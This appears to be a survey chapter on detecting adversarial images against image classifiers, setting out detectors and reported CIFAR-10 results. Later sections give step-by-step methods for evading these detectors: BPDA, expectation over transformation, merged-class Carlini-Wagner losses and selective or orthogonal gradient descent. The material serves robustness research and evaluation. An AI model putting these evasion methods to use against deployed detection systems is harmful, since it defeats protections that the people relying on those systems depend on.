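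On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.6% accuracy, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.72 for FGSM and 0.92 for both JSMA and C&W. For BIM, the AUC was 0.81 when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and 0.95 when it continued for a fixed number of steps. Continuing keeps raising the loss, which makes the attack more damaging by the usual measure, but it also made the images easier to detect.

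The C&W score overstates the detector's strength because Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the attack, whose perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average of only 0.17 on a ResNet like Metzen's. With the L0 version, 92% of adversarial images had a lower density than the clean originals, but Carlini and Wagner found that 80% had a higher density with the L2 version, so a detector that rejects low densities cannot work. Very small perturbations may leave an image closer to the training images of its new class than the original was to those of its own.

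### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how close a point's neighbours are, but not how they are arranged. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give an artificial example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, number of neighbours within a fixed distance and average distance to those neighbours. They propose measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point.

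If points lie evenly along a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in a solid volume it multiplies it by eight. In general, the number grows as rᵐ, where r is the distance and m is the dimension. Ma and colleagues apply this around a single point, where m is called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and estimate it from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

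LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours, and the sum runs from 1 to k. The estimate is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 for three at 3, 3.5 and 4. It is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which tends to happen around a point that lies away from the data.

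Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean ones. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, while an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently. The attacked image probably lies just off the data manifold and has neighbours from several classes. Together, these neighbours spread in more directions than neighbours from a single class would.

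Their detector computes LID at every layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours within a random batch of 100 clean training images. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, including the input, so each image gets 26 LID values, which a logistic regression combines. The defender has to train this regression on examples of an attack. The early layers hardly helped, and the difference between clean and adversarial images was clearest at the final softmax layer.

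The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 for FGSM, 0.83 for BIM that stopped at the boundary, 0.998 for BIM that continued, 0.96 for JSMA and 0.99 for C&W. A detector trained only on FGSM scored 0.93 against C&W, higher than its 0.82 against FGSM itself. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that different attacks lead to regions with similar geometry.

The first experiments on detecting adversarial images by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) used attacks with default settings, and the researchers called the results preliminary. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) soon tested LID on Carlini and Wagner examples of varying confidence, and also on adversarial images computed on another network. LID was ineffective against the images from the other network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

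### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Density and LID both require the detector to compare each new image with many training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by its average activations instead. They also compute one covariance matrix for all the classes, which records how much each activation varies around its class average and how the activations vary together. If f(x) is the list of activations for an image, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, the score is

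M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image is from the class average relative to the normal variation. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class and flags an image as suspicious if its score is very negative.

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image two units from the class average in the first activation has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is quite normal. An image two units away in the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, which is very unusual. By Euclidean distance, the two images would look equally normal.

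The theoretical argument for the Mahalanobis score is that softmax probabilities have the same form as they would if each class's activations followed a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance matrix. But a softmax classifier can also work well without Gaussian activations. Lee and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption by labelling each image with the class whose average was nearest in Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as softmax. This shows that the class averages are placed well enough to tell the classes apart. A detector also depends on how quickly activations become rarer far from those averages, which classification accuracy doesn't measure.

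Two additions improve the score. Before scoring an image, the detector changes it slightly in the direction that raises M, much like FGSM in reverse. In Lee and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar photographs, this helped separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. The detector also adds scores from several layers, using weights from a logistic regression. For DeepFool images, the early layers' scores often worked better than the last layer's.

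On a 34-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 0.999 for FGSM, 0.996 for BIM, 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.96 for C&W. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM alone, its AUC was 0.94 for C&W and 0.78 for DeepFool. Their introduction gives 95.8% as the share of C&W images caught at a 5% false positive rate, but their results give that figure as the AUC. If the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.958 would catch about 79% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate and about 55% at 1%.

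The method is still in use. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) replace the covariance matrix with estimates that a few corrupted samples cannot distort.

### How far the reported scores can be compared

The table gives CIFAR-10 AUCs from three of these papers. Each detector was trained on the attack it was tested on, except that of Feinman and colleagues, which was trained on all the attacks together. Where BIM has two figures, the first is for stopping the attack at the decision boundary and the second is for continuing past it.

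| Detector | Source of the score | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout uncertainty | Feinman and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.92 | n/a | 0.92 |
| Density alone | Ma and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 0.86 | n/a | 0.91 |
| Density and highest class probability | Lee and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.82 | n/a | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LID | Ma and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.998 | 0.96 | n/a | 0.99 |
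| LID | Lee and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.96 | n/a | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Lee and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.996 | n/a | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each new detection method beats the older ones in its own paper, but the older methods' scores vary widely between papers. LID's score against C&W fell from 0.99 in Ma and colleagues' tests to 0.82 in Lee and colleagues', while its score against FGSM rose from 0.82 to 0.997. The two teams used different classifiers, and attacks with the same name can differ in step size, budget or confidence. The drop in LID's score against C&W is larger than the gap between LID and Mahalanobis distance in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

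Changing the attack can even reverse a detector's ranking of clean and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues used FGSM images to train the detector that combines density and highest class probability, then tested it on BIM. On one CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was 0.03, so the detector almost always scored the clean image as more likely to be adversarial than the attacked one. BIM probably pushed the images so far into the wrong class that they looked more typical of it than real photographs do.

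*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, grades detectors from one to five stars by the average detection rate reported in their original papers. The grades therefore depend on each team's choice of classifier and attack settings as well as on the detector's quality.

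## Can they be recognised by how the prediction changes when the image or network is altered?

The detectors in the previous section examine each image as it arrives. A defender can also alter the image slightly, or alter the network, and check whether the prediction changes. A network that recognises a photograph of a frog should still recognise it after slight blurring. A wrong label produced by an attack may change more easily, because the attacker adjusted the image's colour values to suit one particular network.

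The fragility of an adversarial image depends partly on how far the attacker pushes it past the decision boundary. A small disturbance may restore the correct label of a C&W image made with the confidence κ set to 0, but the wrong label may survive if κ is higher.

### Blurring and rounding the image

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, tried one of the simplest alterations, a mean blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. If the attacker's changes to those nine pixels had random signs, averaging would shrink the typical change to a third of its size but leave the picture's broad shapes much the same.

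Li and Li used the blur to recover the correct labels of images that their PCA cascade had already flagged. They tested it only on ImageNet, counting a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. Blurring raised accuracy on attacked images from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original images. A defender can also use the blur to detect attacks, by rejecting any image whose label changes after blurring. The blur would probably degrade clean CIFAR-10 images more than ImageNet images, because its width of three pixels is almost a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

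In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector from such alterations, which they call squeezers. Their best version for CIFAR-10 uses three squeezers.

The first squeezer reduces each colour value from 8 bits to 5, leaving 32 levels about 8 apart. Values of 100 and 102 both become 99, so a change of 2 disappears. But 103 becomes 107, so rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses the midpoint between two levels.

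The second is a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of a 2×2 window. Xu and colleagues take the higher of the two middle values, so the filter returns 104 for a window containing 100, 102, 104 and 255. This removes the single bright value, so the filter works well against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

The third, non-local means, searches a 13×13 area for 3×3 patches that resemble the one around a given pixel, and averages them. This removes noise but blurs edges less than ordinary averaging.

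The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed copy, then compares the probabilities:

score(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁

The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. The score is 0 if no squeezer changes the probabilities and 2 if at least one moves all the probability to different classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1402. At most 5% of the clean images used for tuning scored higher. The detector therefore rejects an image only if at least one squeezer moves more than 57% of the probability to different classes.

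The following probabilities are made up to illustrate one decision. An attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "frog".

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Frog | L1 distance from the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | n/a |
| 5-bit colour | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Median filter | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.75 + 0.03 + 0.78 = 1.56 |
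| Non-local means | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.00 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

The highest distance is 1.56, so the detector rejects the image. If the median filter had produced the same probabilities as non-local means, the score would have been 0.80, and the detector would have accepted the image as a frog.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.84% accuracy, using eleven attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. It detected 84.5% of the successful adversarial images at a false positive rate of 4.9%, with an AUC of 0.957. The next table gives the results for each attack. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the class listed immediately after the correct one, and the second is for attacks targeting the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

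| Attack | Average L2 change | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 21% |
| BIM | 0.37 | 55% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 77% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.45 / 0.53 | 98% / 100% |
| C&W, L2 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 100% / 100% |
| C&W, L0 | 2.10 / 2.53 | 98% / 100% |
| JSMA | 4.95 / 5.49 | 84% / 88% |

The detector did worst against the two simplest attacks, FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these are harder to detect because they make larger changes, but their measurements don't support this for BIM. Its changes were smaller than those of the L∞ version of C&W, in both L2 and L∞, yet the detector caught only 55% of its images, compared with 98% for C&W. Each rate comes from only about 50 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which a squeezer can easily undo, while BIM keeps increasing the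 loss until it has taken all its steps.

The median filter accounted for nearly all of the detector's success, catching 83.6% of the images when used alone. Classifying the filtered image in place of the original would work poorly, since filtering lowered the network's accuracy on clean images to 89.3%. The detector avoids most of this loss because it uses the squeezed copies only for comparison and keeps the original prediction for any image it accepts.

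A false positive rate of 4.9% is high for practical use. When Xu and colleagues lowered it to 1.28%, the detector caught only 61.9% of successful adversarial images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks with stronger settings could easily get past the combined detector.

### Rebuilding the image

Xu and colleagues chose their squeezers by hand. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, instead trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it only on clean images, with some random noise added, so it should reproduce ordinary photographs well and adversarial images less well. The first detector in MagNet measures the reconstruction error,

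E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖₁

where A(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the image if the error is too large.

An adversarial image with a very small perturbation may have a small reconstruction error too. MagNet therefore also runs the classifier on A(x) and compares the result with the prediction for x, much as feature squeezing does. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

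JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q)

This is zero when P and Q are the same. A large change in the logits can barely change a very confident prediction, so Meng and Chen divide the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. Suppose the logits for frog, cat and dog are 20, 5 and 0 for the image and 12, 5 and 0 for the rebuilt copy. Ordinary softmax gives "frog" a probability of at least 99.9% both times. With T = 10, the probability of "frog" drops from 74% to 56%, which the detector can measure. For CIFAR-10, they used one detector with T = 10 and another with T = 40.

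MagNet also tries to repair the images it accepts by giving the classifier A(x) instead of x. Meng and Chen call this part the reformer. Together, the detectors and the reformer lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Meng and Chen report that, against attacks on the classifier alone, MagNet succeeded on 93.7% of images for the L2 version of C&W, 83.0% for L∞, 77.5% for L0, and at least 99.9% for FGSM. They count an image as a success if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly, so these are not detection rates. With the smaller of the two FGSM budgets, the classifier labelled 46% of the attacked images correctly without any defence.

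Xu and colleagues tested the detectors separately, using their own network and attacks. At the same false positive rate of 1.28%, MagNet's detectors caught 50.5% of successful adversarial images and feature squeezing caught 61.9%.

MagNet's reformer and detectors work best against different attacks. When Meng and Chen increased the confidence of C&W on CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected fewer images, but the detectors caught more because the perturbations were larger. MagNet's overall success rate dipped at medium confidence but stayed above 80%.

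All this assumes the attacker doesn't know the autoencoder. Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet fails against one who does, and suggest training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. They tested this with eight autoencoders as reformers and no detectors. Accuracy was almost zero when the attacker and defender used the same autoencoder and about 92% when they used different ones. With a random choice it was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight. They didn't test an attack computed against all eight autoencoders at once.

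### Switching off parts of the network

Feinman and colleagues left the image unchanged and altered the network. Many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Feinman and colleagues kept it on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the predictions varied.

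If ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, ȳ is their average over all the runs and T is the number of runs, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

Here ŷᵀŷ is the sum of the squared probabilities, so U(x) is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. Suppose one run gives frog 90% and cat 10%, and a second gives the reverse. The squared probabilities add up to 0.82 in each run, and the squares of the average probabilities add up to 0.50, so the uncertainty is 0.32. If both runs gave the same probabilities, it would be zero. The detector rejects an image if its uncertainty is above a threshold.

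On Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the adversarial image had higher uncertainty than the original in 75% of cases for FGSM and 93% for both JSMA and the L0 version of C&W. For BIM, the share was 83% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but only 4% when it continued. In the second case, the predictions were nearly always steadier for the adversarial image than for the original, so a detector that looks for high uncertainty would usually have rated the original as more suspicious. Kernel density, their other measure, did well on these images. They report AUCs on CIFAR-10 only for the two measures combined, with 0.855 over all attacks.

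The percentages are also more favourable than those a real test would give, because they come from comparing each attacked image with its own original. A defender doesn't have the original and must use one threshold for all images.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the most effective of the ten detection methods they studied. It caught 95% of adversarial images made with the ordinary C&W attack on CIFAR-10, though they don't state the false positive rate. They later evaded it with an attack designed for that purpose.

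### Adding noise and measuring the logits

Random noise can also change an unstable label. But Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) report in *The Odds are Odd* that noise strong enough to restore the correct label usually reduces accuracy on clean images too much. They use weaker noise and look for a shift in the logits, even if the label stays the same.

Let y be the label that the network gives to an image, and z any other class. The lead of z over y is Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y, which is negative because y has the highest logit. The detector adds random noise η to the image and measures how much the lead changes:

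g(x, η) = [Z(x + η)_z − Z(x + η)_y] − [Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y]

Noise makes most predictions a little less certain, so g tends to be slightly positive even for clean images. The size of the change depends on the classes. For example, noise may shift the prediction for a cat image more toward "dog" than toward "truck". Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of g on clean training images for each pair of classes. The detector averages (g − μ)/σ over many noisy copies of an image and rejects the image if the average reaches the threshold for any class z.

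Suppose an image labelled "frog" has logits of 6 for frog and 4 for cat, and that with added noise these average 5.2 and 4.7. The label is still "frog", but frog's lead over cat has shrunk from 2 to 0.5, a drop of 1.5. If the average drop for clean frog images is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised shift is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 3. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 would reject the image. The shift also suggests that the true label is "cat", so the defender can try to correct the mistake.

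Roth and colleagues conjecture that the shift occurs because the most effective perturbations lie in a narrow cone of directions, and noise moves the image partly out of this cone, back toward its true class. Noise added to a clean image has no such preferred direction.

On CIFAR-10, the method reportedly detected 99% of adversarial images at a false positive rate below 1%. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, and the detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 steps. With correction, the method correctly labelled 96% of clean images and 92% of attacked ones.

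The 92% figure is suspiciously high. The best adversarially trained classifiers keep about 75% accuracy at the same budget, after years of work and with far more computation. The figure is probably so high because ordinary PGD is not designed to control how the logits respond to noise. Roth and colleagues tried some attacks designed against their test and concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade it, but *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) soon presented a way to bypass it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes a successful white-box attack by other researchers, who used PGD with a custom objective.

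### Adding a second condition or a second network

An attacker can try to make the wrong label stable under noise by pushing the image further past the decision boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), by Hu and colleagues, describes a detector that accepts an image only if its prediction is stable under random noise and a gradient attack can change its label within a few steps. The second condition is meant to catch images pushed far past the boundary, since their labels should take more steps to change.

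The second condition requires an image to be easy to attack, as nearly all natural images are on undefended networks. The tiny distances found by C&W show this. An adversarial image that stops near the boundary should fail the noise test, while one that goes far enough to pass it should need too many steps to leave its new class. This argument doesn't rule out adversarial images that meet both conditions. Natural images meet both, and an attacker who knows the conditions can search for a mislabelled image that does too.

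The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, from Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier with a second network that has the same structure. According to Bryniarski and colleagues, who later attacked the detector, the second network begins with a layer that applies a wavelet transform. This layer separates an image into broad shapes and fine detail and gives the parts different weights. The detector computes a score from the disagreement between the two networks and rejects the image if the score is above a threshold.

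Tian and colleagues expect adversarial images to lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary. The second network's boundary is slightly different, so it may label such an image differently, while an ordinary image farther from the boundary keeps its label. The second network has also learned to classify transformed images, so it should make fewer mistakes on transformed clean images than the network used in feature squeezing, which has not been trained on them.

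*AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing body of work on this type of detector, including feature squeezing and newer methods based on frequency transforms. It criticises most of these detectors for relying on only a few measures of instability and ignoring what the image shows.

### Planting a trap in the network

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) deliberately gives the network a weakness and detects attacks that exploit it, whereas all the detectors described so far look for a weakness in the adversarial image. The method adapts backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that a secret pattern triggers a chosen label.

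In this defence, the defender plants a pattern called a trapdoor. To protect the label "frog", for example, the defender adds a faint checkerboard to copies of training images from other classes, labels those copies "frog" and trains the network on them together with the ordinary images. The network still classifies clean photographs normally, but it also learns to label images with the checkerboard "frog". Protecting all ten CIFAR-10 classes would require a pattern for each.

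An attacker who wants the label "frog" follows the gradient toward it. Because the trapdoor makes that label easy to reach, the attack tends to find a perturbation that affects the network much as the checkerboard does, even if it looks different. The defender has already recorded the checkerboard's signature, which is the typical activations it produces in an inner layer. The detector rejects any new image whose activations are too similar to this signature.

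The trapdoor doesn't depend on the wrong label being fragile, so pushing the image deeper into the wrong class isn't an obvious way to evade it. But it works only if the attacker takes the planted route. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* reports that the method withstood a range of standard attacks, including black-box attacks and attacks computed on substitute models. Before the paper's final version, its authors and an outside collaborator worked on attacks aimed at the trapdoors themselves, which weakened the defence.

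## How does an attacker evade a detector it knows about?

Most of the detection rates in the last two sections come from attacks on the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker sets out to fool the detector as well. Let g(x) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts an image when g(x) is negative. For a target label t, the attacker needs an image x′ that meets three conditions:

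‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  C(x′) = t,  g(x′) < 0

An attacker can evade some detectors with existing methods. Grosse and colleagues add an "adversarial" class to the classifier, so an image that C&W gets the extended network to label "frog" also evades detection. Li and Li's blur acts as one more convolutional layer at the front of the network, and an attacker can compute gradients through it as through any other layer. But if the detector is a separate network or a statistical test, the attacker has to find a way to combine it with the classifier.

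### Combining the classifier and the detector

The budget is the easy condition, because PGD's projection enforces it. There is no such shortcut for the set of images that a detector accepts, which has a complicated shape. Attackers therefore usually replace the third condition with a penalty:

minimise L(x′) + λ·g(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target label, which is low when the network outputs t, and λ sets how much the detector's score counts. This method is called Lagrangian relaxation, and C&W also uses it when it adds c·ℓ to the distance. The theory behind it holds for convex functions, which have a single valley, but neural networks are not convex. In practice, attackers try many values of λ. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector with two scores and tests it against an attack that uses a sum of this kind, varying the weight on the detector.

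Carlini and Wagner found a neater way to attack detectors that are neural networks. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function G with an additional class for adversarial images. If N is the number of ordinary classes and D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive for images it flags, then

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

The cat image has logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. If D(x) is 0.5, the additional class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6, the highest value, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the additional class gets only 2, and the label is still "cat". This works as long as the highest logit is positive. The attacker runs ordinary C&W on G with the target "frog". The attack succeeds only if frog has a higher value than every other class, including "adversarial", so that the classifier outputs "frog" and the detector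 accepts the image.

They chose this formula because it is nearly linear in the logits. Using the detector's probability instead of its logit would bring back the flat regions that make softmax probabilities hard to attack.

Kernel density has no logit, so for Feinman and colleagues' density detector they added a second loss to C&W's own:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

K is the density, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The logarithm keeps the values within a manageable range. The penalty falls to zero once the image has a higher density than half the training images, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the density further. The attack had two phases. The first found an ordinary C&W image, and the second started from that image and searched with both losses, which allowed a different c in each phase. Only MNIST required this attack, because the detector had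 already failed against ordinary C&W on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking and how to get around it

A joint loss helps an attacker only if following its gradient leads to images that fool both the classifier and the detector, and many defences mask their gradients, often unintentionally. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

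The gradients failed for three reasons. Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A few run a long optimisation on every image, and the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large as it passes back through the steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists four warning signs of masking:

- FGSM does better than an attack with many steps.
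- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The classifier still gets some images right when the attacker has no budget limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

#### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

The 5-bit rounding in feature squeezing has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker learns nothing from it. But the rounded image r(x) is almost the same as x, so on average the output rises about as fast as the input. The attacker can therefore run the image through the rounding step and the classifier as usual, then pretend on the backward pass that the rounding step returned its input unchanged:

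∇ₓ f(r(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point r(x)

This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). More generally, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with any smooth function that behaves similarly, but only on the backward pass. In the cases that *Obfuscated Gradients* describes, using the replacement on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless, presumably because the attacker was then computing losses for a different network.

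The defence thermometer encoding shows how much difference this can make. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, against an attack they had built for the purpose. BPDA replaced each sharp jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp and cut accuracy to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that *Obfuscated Gradients* gives for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against the designers' weaker attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

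Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that BPDA suits only steps that are already almost differentiable. Hu and colleagues' detector, for example, counts how many steps an attack needs to change an image's label, and no obvious smooth function approximates that count. To evade the detector without differentiating the count, Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back toward the original until the detector accepted it.

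*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends a change of variables against defences that clean each image with a long optimisation. The attacker searches only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient through that step.

#### Averaging over randomness

If a defence is random, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker wants a low loss on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

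∇E[L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(x, rᵢ)

Here r stands for the defence's random choices, and r₁, …, rₙ are n separate draws. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. EOT with ten draws per step reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

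Tramèr and colleagues measured how much averaging gradients helped their attack on ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. PGD with BPDA alone left 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. Also averaging each gradient over 40 random draws reduced that to 15%.

Against a randomized defence, an attacker should sample new random patterns at each step of the attack. One ImageNet defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers attacked it using a fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Sampling new patterns during the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

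Averaging can help even when the defence isn't random. "k-winners take all" is a network design that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted to make gradients useless, and they succeeded, because the loss jumps after changes of less than 0.1% of the brightness range. An attacker can smooth out the jumps by averaging gradients at many random points around the image. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points per step and cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

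A better gradient doesn't help if the attacker is minimising the wrong loss. Roth and colleagues tried PGD with EOT against their own noise test, but it seldom evaded detection. EOT's averaging made the wrong label stable under noise, but PGD still pushed the network's confidence far above its level on a normal image, which the test also detects. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the test by changing the objective to match the attacked image's logits to those of a real photograph from another class.

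### The attack on dropout uncertainty

The success of Carlini and Wagner's attack on Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector also depended on the choice of loss. The detector rejects an image if its uncertainty U(x) is above a threshold τ. With 30 runs per image, it had caught 95% of adversarial images made with the ordinary C&W attack on CIFAR-10.

They first tried the approach that had worked on other detectors, giving the additional class in G the value

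G(x)_{N+1} = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

This exceeds the highest ordinary logit exactly when U(x) is above τ, so in principle C&W should find images that pass. But the detector still caught 60% of the images it found, because U is computed from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c works throughout the search.

Their second attempt dropped the detector's score from the loss. They sampled K versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the C&W losses:

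ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

where ℓⱼ is computed from the logits of the j-th version. If every sampled version confidently outputs the target label, other random versions are likely to do so too. The predictions then barely vary, and the detector has nothing to flag.

Suppose an attacker wants the label "frog", κ is 0 and K is 3. Two versions already output "frog", but the third's logit for "cat" is 2 higher than its logit for "frog". Only the third version adds to the loss, contributing 2, so the next step targets that version. Every term uses logits, which keeps the gradients at a workable size.

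This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes with an average L2 norm of about 1.1 on CIFAR-10, roughly five times the distance for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner still describe the changes as imperceptible. But 1.1 is more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses, so an attacker limited to that budget would probably have failed on many images.

The attack needs the additional distance because each run with dropout is in effect a new network, so its images have to fool networks that the attacker hasn't seen. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that images that transfer in this way needed about four times as much distortion as ordinary adversarial images. They considered the dropout method the only one of the ten they tested that they had not completely broken, and they called randomness the most promising direction for future work. EOT still broke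 later random defences at 8/255. That limit allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so those results don't contradict the idea that randomness forces an attacker to use more distortion.

### Wasted perturbation

Even with good gradients, optimizing the weighted sum L + λg can use the perturbation budget badly. If λ is too large, the attacker may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still outputs the correct label. If λ is too small, the classifier may assign very high confidence to the wrong label while the detector still rejects the image. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. There may be no single λ that avoids it, because the value that works near the end of a search may be wrong at the beginning.

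An attack also wastes perturbation if its detector term is badly chosen. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked has a separate detector for each class, and an image passes if the detector for its predicted class accepts it. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier predicts "frog", raising the truck detector's score doesn't help the image pass. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed one target class at a time, perturbed the image until the classifier predicted that class by a small margin, and then raised only that class's detector score. At a 5% false positive rate, this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

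#### Selective gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues turned the idea of working only on what still needs work into a general method, selective gradient descent. At each step, the attacker checks the classifier's current label. If it isn't the target, the attacker takes a step to lower the classifier's loss L and ignores the detector. If it is, the attacker takes a step to lower the detector's score g and ignores the classifier. Because each step lowers only one of the two, there is no weight λ to tune.

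*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) tests its own detector with a simpler alternation, in which odd-numbered steps attack the classifier and even-numbered steps attack the detector. This also avoids λ, but it spends half the steps on each model even when the attack has already fooled that model.

#### Orthogonal gradient descent

Selective descent can get stuck undoing its own work. When a change that fools the classifier also makes the image look more suspicious, a step that lowers L raises g, and the next step on g brings back the old label. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that causes the conflict. When the label is still wrong for the attacker, the direction is

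∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

The second term is the component of ∇L along ∇g. Subtracting it leaves a vector perpendicular to ∇g, so a small step against that vector lowers L and leaves g almost unchanged.

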